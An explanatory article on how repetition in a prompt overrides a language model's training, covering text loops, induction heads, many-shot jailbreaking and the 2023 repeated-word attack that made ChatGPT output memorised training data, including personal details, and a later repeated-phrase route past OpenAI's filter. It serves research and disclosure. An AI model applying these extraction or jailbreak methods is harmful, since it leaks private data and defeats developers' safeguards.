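# Why Repetition in a Prompt Can Override a Language Model's Training

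## How a model reads a prompt and what safety training changes

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tendencies a model learns in training, called its trained dispositions, persist in most conversations, but some prompts override them. One kind of prompt that does this takes no technical skill to write, because it only repeats a word, a passage, or examples of the same behavior.

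Training a language model takes far more effort than making it fail with a repeated word. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training run at the Allen Institute for AI, which took about 47 days of initial training and 9 days of further training for a model with 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that determine its output). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, towards a practical ceiling of around nine months. Yet *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a failure that ordinary users can cause by repeating one word. Explaining this failure requires describing how a model processes a prompt and what training changes in the model.

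### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with no content of its own, before the first word. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of numbers, its embedding, and the prompt enters the network as a sequence of these vectors. The network's output is a probability for every token that could come next. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, write this as

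$$p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the probability of token $t_i$ given all the tokens before it. Software picks one token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The context window is the number of tokens that a model can process at once. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with a window of 8,192 tokens and later extended it to about 65,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for several recent versions of Claude, the company's commercial model, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any pasted documents and the user's latest message all share this window as a single sequence. The markers that separate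 one speaker from another are also tokens in that sequence.

A language model processes its input through a series of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer updates the vector that represents each token, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that each layer combines attention, which moves information between positions, with a feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own. Through attention, the word "river" can change the representation of "bank" later in the same sentence.

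### Attention with three tokens

Attention computes each token's new representation as a weighted mix of information from that token and earlier ones. Three learned matrices turn each hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, and the value is the information that the weight multiplies. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. With a mask $M$ added, it reads

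$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. The causal mask $M$ is zero where a token looks at itself or backwards, and minus infinity where it would look ahead. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_{ij}$ of token $i$ into weights:

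$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that in masked attention, a mask entry of minus infinity makes the corresponding weight zero because $e^{-\infty}$ is zero.

Take the three tokens "the cat sat", with invented scores. For "sat", let the scores be 2 for "the", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "sat" itself. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by that total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For "cat", let both permitted scores be 1, so that each weight is one half. The whole set of weights is then:

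| Token being updated | Weight on "the" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "sat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| sat | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 |

If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 (in practice they are long vectors), the output for "sat" would be about 14.2.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls each row a probability vector. Its weights sum to one because each is an exponential divided by the total of all the exponentials, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall. Raising the score of "cat" from 1 to 3 in the bottom row increases its weight from 0.245 to 0.705 and lowers the weight of "the" from 0.665 to 0.259, although the score of "the" is unchanged. Adding tokens also lowers the weights of the others. With a hundred copies of "cat" in the prompt, each at a score of 1, the weight on "the" would fall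 below 3%. A real layer runs many attention heads side by side, each with its own scores, so dilution in one head does not mean that the information is lost. Real models also develop attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive far more attention than their meaning warrants, and these affect how models handle repeated words.

### What training changes

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a body of text, close to six trillion tokens for Olmo 3. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a dangerous question with an answer, a refusal or another question, depending on what tends to come after such text.

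Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, according to *Value Drifts* (2025). It applies the same kind of adjustment to a smaller set of requests paired with good responses, which for harmful requests are refusals. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In its most direct form, described in *WildTrace* (2026), it makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring system rewards some of them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring responses more likely. One common version penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

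These later stages have often used much less computation than pretraining. Türkoğlu cites 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for pretraining OpenAI's GPT-3, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning in the project that taught models of that family to follow instructions. The later stages have since taken a larger share. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning on one version of Olmo for an extra 21 days. In any case, the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to how firmly a disposition holds.

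All of these stages change the model's weights, and through them the probabilities of its responses. None of them installs a separate rule that inspects a request and blocks the answer. A refusal is an ordinary response that training has made very probable after certain prompts. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured, for five models, the probability that a response opens with one of 22 typical refusal phrases. This probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the safety-trained models, and fine-tuning on harmful examples cut it to between 0.03 and 0.07.

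Saglam and Kalogerias point out that safety-trained models tend either to refuse or to comply, with little in between, but the same model can do both when given the same request repeatedly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and old model, without using any tricks. On one try each, it answered none. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, a strict automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because some outputs were incoherent and a judge can err in picking the worst of a hundred. The researchers interpret the result as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", which fits the way the training works. Refusal also seems to be a matter of degree in a model without safety training. Anthropic's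 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that such a version still refused, or underperformed on, a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and Wies, 2023) proves that, within its mathematical framework, if a model has any nonzero probability of a behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it, and the probability of triggering it rises with the prompt's length. The theorem does not show how to find such a prompt or how long it must be, and training can affect both. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that prefixes that steer towards harm had less effect on a model with extra training in beneficial traits than on a comparison model trained with the same amount of computation.

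A company can also enforce rules outside the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* attributes some of the earlier Fable 5's refusals to classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request and are named in the reply the developer receives. The product may therefore still refuse a prompt that gets past the model's safety training.

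The prompt affects the same probabilities as training does. In in-context learning, examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Türkoğlu recounts that in the original GPT-3 experiments, adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. That result left open whether such examples teach the model a task or help it recognise one from its training. Either way, examples can raise the probability of a response that safety training has lowered, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the training will have the stronger effect.

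### Two ways to measure the change

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It is hard to compare across studies because researchers count successes differently. Many count a request as a success if any of several tries works, and Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per try reaches about 60% over 90 independent tries. The rate depends just as much on how responses are judged. In their tests, translating requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% under the strict judge. Many of the responses counted as successes only translated the request back. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of these rates often compare different quantities.

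Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a particular response, so a lower value means the response is more likely. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000, and a few examples in the prompt raise this to 1 in 1,000. A tester who sends 100 such requests, one try each, has a 99% chance of seeing no successes before the change and a 90% chance after it. The measured attack success rate will most likely be zero both times, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which shows the tenfold increase.

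Anil, Durmus and colleagues chose log-probabilities for this reason in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives a real example in which refusal is the rare response. None of its 658 rewritten prompts drew a detectable refusal, but one fixed refusal sentence was much more likely on them than on the original versions, with an average negative log-likelihood of 8.4 instead of 24.5. However, the measure requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies withhold. It also scores only one particular text, so that text's negative log-likelihood can fall while the model still refuses almost every time.

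### What repeats, and what "override" means

Repetition in a prompt can mean three things. A single token can recur, as when a prompt contains the same word hundreds of times. A passage can recur word for word, as when someone pastes in the same sentence or worked example many times. Or only a kind of behaviour can recur, as when a prompt contains a hundred questions on different subjects, each with a rude answer. A model can continue a verbatim passage by finding the earlier copy and repeating what came next. The rude answers may have hardly a phrase in common, so a model can continue that series only by detecting that they are all rude.

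"Override" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that the model malfunctions, as in the repeated-token divergence that Yona and colleagues study, where a model asked to repeat a word starts to output unrelated text. It can also mean that the model functions normally and follows the prompt against its training. In many-shot jailbreaking, for example, an attacker fills the prompt with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations (example requests with responses) of unwanted behaviour, and the model continues the pattern. Yona and colleagues could patch the malfunction without harming the model's general performance, but Anil and colleagues warn that many-shot jailbreaking may be hard to block without damaging in-context learning as a whole.

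Verbatim passages don't fit either description neatly. A model that follows ten identical sentences with an eleventh has made a good prediction, but it has failed if it keeps producing that sentence when the user wants something new. The same rise in the sentence's probability may cause both results.

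## 2019 to 2023: Repeated text makes further repetition more likely

A language model often gets stuck in a loop when software always picks its most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had OpenAI's GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as looping if it ended with the same phrase of two or more tokens at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.66% of continuations, compared with 0.28% of the human originals. When they drew tokens at random from the model's full probability distribution, the rate fell to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent.

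The model gave the greedy text a higher probability per token than the human text, so the loops don't come from a failure to find more probable text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, was 1.50 for the greedy text and 12.38 for the human text, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.08. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so natural writing regularly includes improbable words. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. At a share of 95%, it produced loops in 0.36% of cases.

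This explains why the most probable text is dull, but not why a model gets stuck repeating one sentence. Holtzman and colleagues pointed to a feedback effect in which a phrase became more probable each time it recurred in the context. They found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones, but they illustrated the effect rather than measuring it systematically.

### Measuring the next copy

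In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability that a model will repeat it again. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. They then pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each token of the next copy. In their example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, novels, and a generator of random token sequences.

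Their main measure is the average token probability. For a sentence $s$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$ that has already occurred $n$ times, it is

$$\text{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p(x_l \mid \underbrace{s, \dots, s}_{n\ \text{copies}}, x_1, \dots, x_{l-1}).$$

They also computed the share of tokens whose probability had risen since the sentence's first occurrence, and a "winner rate", the share of tokens that had risen and were now the model's top choice. Greedy decoding always outputs the top choice.

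In all three collections, more than 90% of tokens became more probable after a single earlier copy of the sentence. All three measures then rose with further copies before levelling off. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. It has little direct precedent in human writing, since only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the previous one.

Xu and colleagues split the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by their initial probability $\text{TP}_0$, and the groups that began higher reached higher average probabilities and winner rates. Greedy decoding produces likely sentences by construction, so its sentences are the most prone to repeat. The researchers do not offer a mechanism for the difference between groups. Part of it may reflect the higher starting probabilities, because the measure records the level a probability reaches rather than its proportional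 increase.

Whether a model keeps repeating a sentence depends heavily on the decoding method. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.3, random sampling completes the next copy about 6 times in a million. At 0.9 per token it does so 35% of the time, and at 0.99 about 90%. Sampling therefore has a good chance of leaving a loop until repetition has pushed each token's probability close to 1. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it continues the copy as long as each token in it ranks first, even at a probability of 0.3.

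Xu and colleagues pasted the sentences in by hand, which isolates the effect of the number of copies, but models don't normally start repeating themselves this way. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) studied text that GPT-2 XL generated itself. Under greedy decoding, four-token sequences that recurred with a higher probability than before made up 37.82% of the total, compared with 1.71% under nucleus sampling. However, greedy text also contains more repeats to begin with, so this figure reflects both how often sequences repeat and how often their probability rises when they do.

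### Training data or feedback?

Xu and colleagues did not explain why a model raises these probabilities. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that the cause lies in the training data and that self-reinforcement is a by-product. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by the share of two-word sequences that were duplicates, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This is a correlation, and texts sorted this way probably also differ in subject and style.

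Their stronger experiment intervened in training. "Repetition dropout" hides repeated word sequences from the model's attention at random while it trains, here at a rate of 0.6. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. On Wikitext-103, with greedy decoding, the results were:

| Training method | Duplicate two-word sequences in output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
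| Ordinary | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated sequences hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

The control rules out the possibility that hiding any tokens would reduce looping. The last column shows that the model became worse at predicting real text, which suggests that attention to repeats is useful. But the experiment cannot separate the two accounts as cleanly as Li and colleagues suggest, because hiding repeats both removes repetition from the data the model sees and deprives the model of practice in copying from its context. We would expect fewer loops whether the data or the copying mechanism causes them.

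To reduce self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed each token's probability down to half its value in the previous copy. After this, probabilities fell as copies accumulated, and duplicate sentences in greedy output dropped from 14.50% to 2.85%. Training can therefore reverse self-reinforcement, which is not a fixed consequence of the architecture. The size of the benefit is less certain. Xu and colleagues report that duplicate four-word sequences fell from 44.20% to 22.00%, but when Li and colleagues tried the method, the drop was only from 32.64% to 28.34%.

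The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Training data can explain how a model acquires the tendency to copy, and feedback can explain how one copied sentence turns into fifty. It is still odd that a model learns to repeat whole sentences from text that almost never repeats them. Li and colleagues' analysis of 300 repeated word pairs offers a partial explanation. About half of the repetitions served a grammatical purpose, and about a quarter were tied to the subject of the text, like the word "generals" in an article on military uniforms. Hiding the earlier occurrence made the subject-related words noticeably less probable but hardly affected the grammatical ones. A model may therefore learn from ordinary topical repetition to predict words it has already seen, and do so even where no human writer would repeat them.

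### Induction heads on a five-token sequence

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that can do this copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it then. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates the pair with the sequence A B C A B, where the model has to predict the sixth token:

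1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the token after it. The hidden state of C, in third place, now carries the information that B came before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head works on the current token, the second B. Its query matches keys that carry the information "B came before". The C in third place has such a key, so it receives most of the attention.
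3. The value that the head takes from this position raises the score of C as the next token.

After the model outputs C, the same steps raise the score of A, which followed C earlier. These steps don't depend on what A, B and C are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking which heads attend to the right place and raise the right token's score.

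An invented example shows how further copies could strengthen the prediction. Suppose that the induction head gives a matching token a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0. In A B C A B there is one match among five tokens, and the softmax gives it a weight of $e^2/(e^2+4)$, or 0.65. With $n$ full copies of A B C followed by A B, there are $n$ matches and $2n+2$ other tokens, so the combined weight on C is

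$$\frac{n e^2}{n e^2 + 2n + 2}.$$

This gives 0.71 for two copies and 0.77 for ten, approaching a ceiling of 0.79. The curve rises quickly and then levels off, like the one Xu and colleagues measured. The resemblance does not prove that induction heads produce the measured curve, because many other parts of a real model also affect the output.

The evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is stronger for small models than for large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models with attention but no feed-forward networks, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token. In every model with more than one layer, the heads formed during a short phase early in training, while in-context learning improved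 sharply. For large models, they describe their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as correlational. They also suggest that related heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, an idea later work used to explain the effect of many examples.

### A single repeated token

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, connected research on loops with research on in-context learning. They first reproduced the effect in larger models, from Meta's OPT and LLaMA families, with up to 65 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Probabilities for sentences of random tokens also rose to nearly 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had earlier seen a weaker effect. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models and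 far more training data may account for the difference.

Yan and colleagues then took a random sequence, kept some positions fixed, and filled the others with new random tokens in every copy. Even one fixed token became more probable as the copies accumulated. With two adjacent fixed tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. With other tokens between them, it rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. They call this effect token co-occurrence reinforcement. The more often two tokens appear together in the context, the more strongly the earlier one predicts the later one. A repeated sentence is a special case in which every token is linked this way to all the tokens before it.

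Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, a word was more likely to occur again the more times it had already occurred. A model has to learn this pattern to predict such text well, which supports Li and colleagues' account of the cause. Yan and colleagues also blocked each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the token just before it, and reinforcement between neighbouring tokens became ten times weaker. This would be expected if the effect relied on previous-token heads, but the block also disrupts anything else that uses the preceding token.

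Yan and colleagues tested the link between repetition and in-context learning with multiple-choice questions. A set of demonstrations repeats the word "Answer:" and the letters A to D even when the questions have nothing in common. When the researchers replaced the text of the questions and options in the demonstrations with random tokens, LLaMA-65B still kept its answers to those four letters. It did so much less often when they replaced the repeated labels with synonyms. Repetition can also lead the model to wrong answers. With five demonstrations that all had D as the correct answer, accuracy on questions whose answer was D rose from 59.5% with ordinary demonstrations to 77.2%, but accuracy on the rest fell from 64.4% to 58.1%.

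So part of what looks like learning from examples is reinforcement of recurring tokens. The earlier example of the rude answers shows that reinforcement can't explain all of it. Yan and colleagues restrict their claims to surface patterns.

### Loops in newer models

Later research has looked for the parts of a model that keep a loop going. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, could learn from ten examples to tell whether a short string such as XHXH contained a pattern. Switching off three or more of the strongest induction heads lowered its success on strings with a letter pattern by about 75%. They also found "repetition neurons", units in the feed-forward networks that become more active once text starts to loop. Switching these off in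 the last layers reduced pattern recognition by up to 60%, but switching them off in the middle layers reduced looping with little harm to pattern recognition. Looping and in-context learning therefore share some components, but a developer can reduce looping without giving up in-context learning.

Distinct mechanisms probably sustain repetition, as Mahaut and Franzon argue in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025). The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the two they found as a specialised circuit of attention heads and feed-forward networks that responds to repetition in the context and makes high-confidence predictions. The survey also describes a theory that loops occur when induction heads outweigh the contributions of other heads.

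Some recent models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning, using problems from a school mathematics contest. All of them looped when the sampling was close to greedy. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and models trained to imitate a stronger model looped far more than that model did. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found loops in small models that transcribe scanned documents. A looping request runs until it hits the length limit, which in some cases nearly doubled the computing time for a whole batch of requests. Training the models to disfavour looping transcriptions cut the rate of looping by up to 87.6%. The models in these studies are mostly small and open, and the largest commercial systems may loop less.

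### A problem of text quality

Until late 2023, researchers treated repetition mainly as a defect in generated writing. Holtzman and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues judged their remedies by how varied, coherent and human the output seemed. Nobody in this line of work proposed that a looping model was dangerous. Some researchers did see wider risks in the underlying ability to learn from context. Olsson and colleagues noted that it makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate, and Yan and colleagues warned that someone could plant misleading patterns in demonstrations to steer the answers. Neither group tested whether repetition could weaken a refusal or extract private text. The security question became pressing at the end of 2023, when a request to repeat one word made OpenAI's ChatGPT output parts of its training data.

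## 2023: Repeating one word made ChatGPT output its training data

In July 2023, while working on an unrelated project, Google DeepMind researcher Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when a prompt contained the same word several times in a row. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the research team's account for general readers, the team didn't understand what they had found until 31 July, when they discovered that long stretches of the strange output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models.

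For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered to developers, to repeat a single word forever. The model wrote the word several hundred times, then began producing other text (repeated-token divergence). Most of this text was nonsense, but a small part reproduced web pages, books and computer code word for word.

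### Recognising training data

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not directly check whether a passage was memorised or invented. As a substitute, they merged four public collections of text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte dataset. To search it, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Because the list is sorted, finding a passage among a trillion entries takes only about 40 comparisons.

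The researchers counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, matched the index exactly. They had checked recent news articles and found that, apart from quotations, none shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the index, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

This method misses much of the text that is online. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150, but the index contained only 70.

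### What 200 dollars bought

The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for 200 dollars in fees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives the number as 27,171, which is less than a cent per passage. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT produced more than 93% of the passages only once, which suggests that the team would have found many more with a bigger budget. Their estimate of about a gigabyte in total is much less certain, because it assumes that the number of distinct passages would grow as it did for GPT-Neo, a smaller open model.

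The passages included whole poems, paragraphs from novels and the abstract of a paper in *Nature*. Of 15,000 outputs the team checked, 16.9% included personal information, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays, that also appeared in the index. The 2025 version, which counts only phone numbers and email addresses and uses different software, gives 9.5%.

The researchers also tried an older extraction method on ChatGPT. They gave it random five-token snippets from Wikipedia to continue and collected 50 million tokens of output. Copied passages made up 0.02% of those tokens. With the repeated word, the rate was roughly 3%, about 150 times higher.

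Repeating the most effective word made ChatGPT output memorised text 164 times as often as repeating one of the least effective, although both were common English words. Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorised text even when it did diverge.

In the 2023 tests, repeating a word never made ChatGPT output its training data if the tokenizer split that word into several tokens. The researchers examined this more closely in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, because OpenAI published its token probabilities. After about 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability of another copy fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, that probability stayed above 99% after several thousand copies.

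The longer words behave as self-reinforcement would predict. A single token starts out the same way, but then its probability collapses. Something breaks the loop, so divergence is not just an extreme case of the loops that earlier researchers had studied. The contrast between single tokens and longer words is not absolute, however. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, reports that repeating two or three tokens causes divergence less consistently.

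### Why chat training had hidden the problem

Researchers already knew that language models memorise some of their training data, and members of the same team had earlier extracted about 600 examples from GPT-2. ChatGPT seemed to be an exception. When prompted with the Wikipedia snippets, it reproduced training data at a rate of 0.02%, compared with 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a small open model, and 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Either ChatGPT had memorised very little, or its chat training stopped it from reproducing what it had memorised.

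Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, removed the last 50 tokens from each, and prompted ChatGPT with the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, even though it had already written every one in full. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model, completed 75%. That model had evidently retained most of the memorised text, and ChatGPT had too but rarely produced it in response to an ordinary prompt.

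The 2025 version adds a second line of evidence, from fine-tuning. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train ChatGPT on 1,000 documents from The Pile, so that it would continue a text instead of chatting about it. This cost $3 and raised the share of memorised tokens in its output from 0.08% to 4.27%. When they used 1,000 passages from the repeated-word experiment instead, the share reached 16.87%. These figures exclude any text that appeared in the fine-tuning data. A thousand documents could hardly have taught the model all this other material, so the fine-tuning must have exposed text that was already there. Fine-tuning also worked on GPT-4, where the share rose from 0.60% to 11.35%, although the repeated word had not worked on that model in their tests.

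Several independent researchers came across the behaviour in early August 2023, before the study came out. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, report that the file-hosting company Dropbox, where they worked, had seen repeated characters disrupt ChatGPT's responses that April, but they thought ChatGPT had made up the output. The study's team estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT without anyone noticing how readily it could release training data.

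### A conjecture about the cause

Nasr and colleagues offered two explanations and presented both as speculation. The first, for why ChatGPT had memorised so much, was that OpenAI may have trained it on the same data many times, which earlier research had linked to more memorisation.

During pretraining, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. OpenAI prevents users from inserting this marker, but the researchers suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect. If so, the model would disregard the instruction and the chat format and begin a new document as it did in pretraining, which would explain why it stopped behaving like a chatbot.

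They tested part of this idea on LLaMA 7B, an open model that also diverges. As a token was repeated, the attention queries in the last layer came to resemble the query of the beginning-of-sequence token. That supports the idea of a reset, but LLaMA 7B did not output any training data in this test, so the result can't explain the leak. A reset also doesn't explain why ChatGPT, given the repeated word, output memorised text at about three times the rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which did so without diverging. Yona and colleagues later traced divergence in several open models to the mechanism behind attention sinks.

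### OpenAI's patch and its limits

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023, waited the customary 90 days and published on 28 November. By then, OpenAI had begun to block the method. ChatGPT refused the request when a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT flagged such requests as breaking its rules. The warning said only that they "may violate" the policy or terms, and Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation of its terms* found no explicit ban in the terms. According to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, the method still worked on a version of GPT-3.5 that Microsoft offered through its Azure cloud service.

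*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is one way to take advantage of it. For example, a website has a vulnerability if it builds database commands out of whatever its users type. A filter can block one malicious command, but attackers can write others. In ChatGPT, the repeated word was the exploit. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training data and that it could diverge from its usual chatbot behaviour, and a filter on repeated words fixes neither.

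In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood discovered that the filter blocked only single repeated tokens. When they repeated a two-token phrase, GPT-3.5 responded with sentences from a software manual. With another phrase, GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis that closely matched one translation. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed that both were training data extraction vulnerabilities, and by 29 January it had extended the filter to repeated phrases.

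These are individual examples rather than measured rates, and the evidence of memorisation is weaker than in the original study. Breitenbach and Wood found no match longer than 43 tokens in any sentence from the manual, so the output might not have met the 50-token rule. Still, the examples show that longer phrases can cause divergence, and that GPT-4 could diverge too.

The filter also blocked users who weren't attacking the model. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that a simple prompt that had always worked now triggered an error about repetition. *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History* describes a user who asks for the word "hello" 200 times. The model's reply becomes part of the conversation, so the filter blocks the user's next message. These two complaints don't establish how common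 such errors were.

### Later tests on other models

Researchers have since found divergence in many models, but have not found leaks on the scale of ChatGPT's in any of them. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged, but LLaMA 65B produced memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases, and two Pythia models did so in less than 0.05%. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), Ko, Billa and colleagues tried 500 different repeated-token prompts on each of several open models. Google has run a similar test on its own models, most recently in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with 3,750 prompts using 125 different characters.

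| Model | Source | Share that diverged | Memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nasr and colleagues | 44% | 0.35% of tokens in divergent outputs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | *Gemini 2.5* | about 69% | about 0.2% of divergent text* |
| Gemini 2.5 family | *Gemini 2.5* | about 59% | about 0.2% of divergent text* |
| Llama 2 70B | Ko and colleagues | 78% | 0.2% of all responses |

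*One figure for both groups of models.

The last column mixes two measures. For Llama 2 70B, 0.2% means one response out of 500. Outside researchers must also use substitutes for the training data, so they may miss some leaks. Still, Google's models kept diverging in about half or more of the tests, well after the problem became public, and very little of what they wrote after diverging was memorised.

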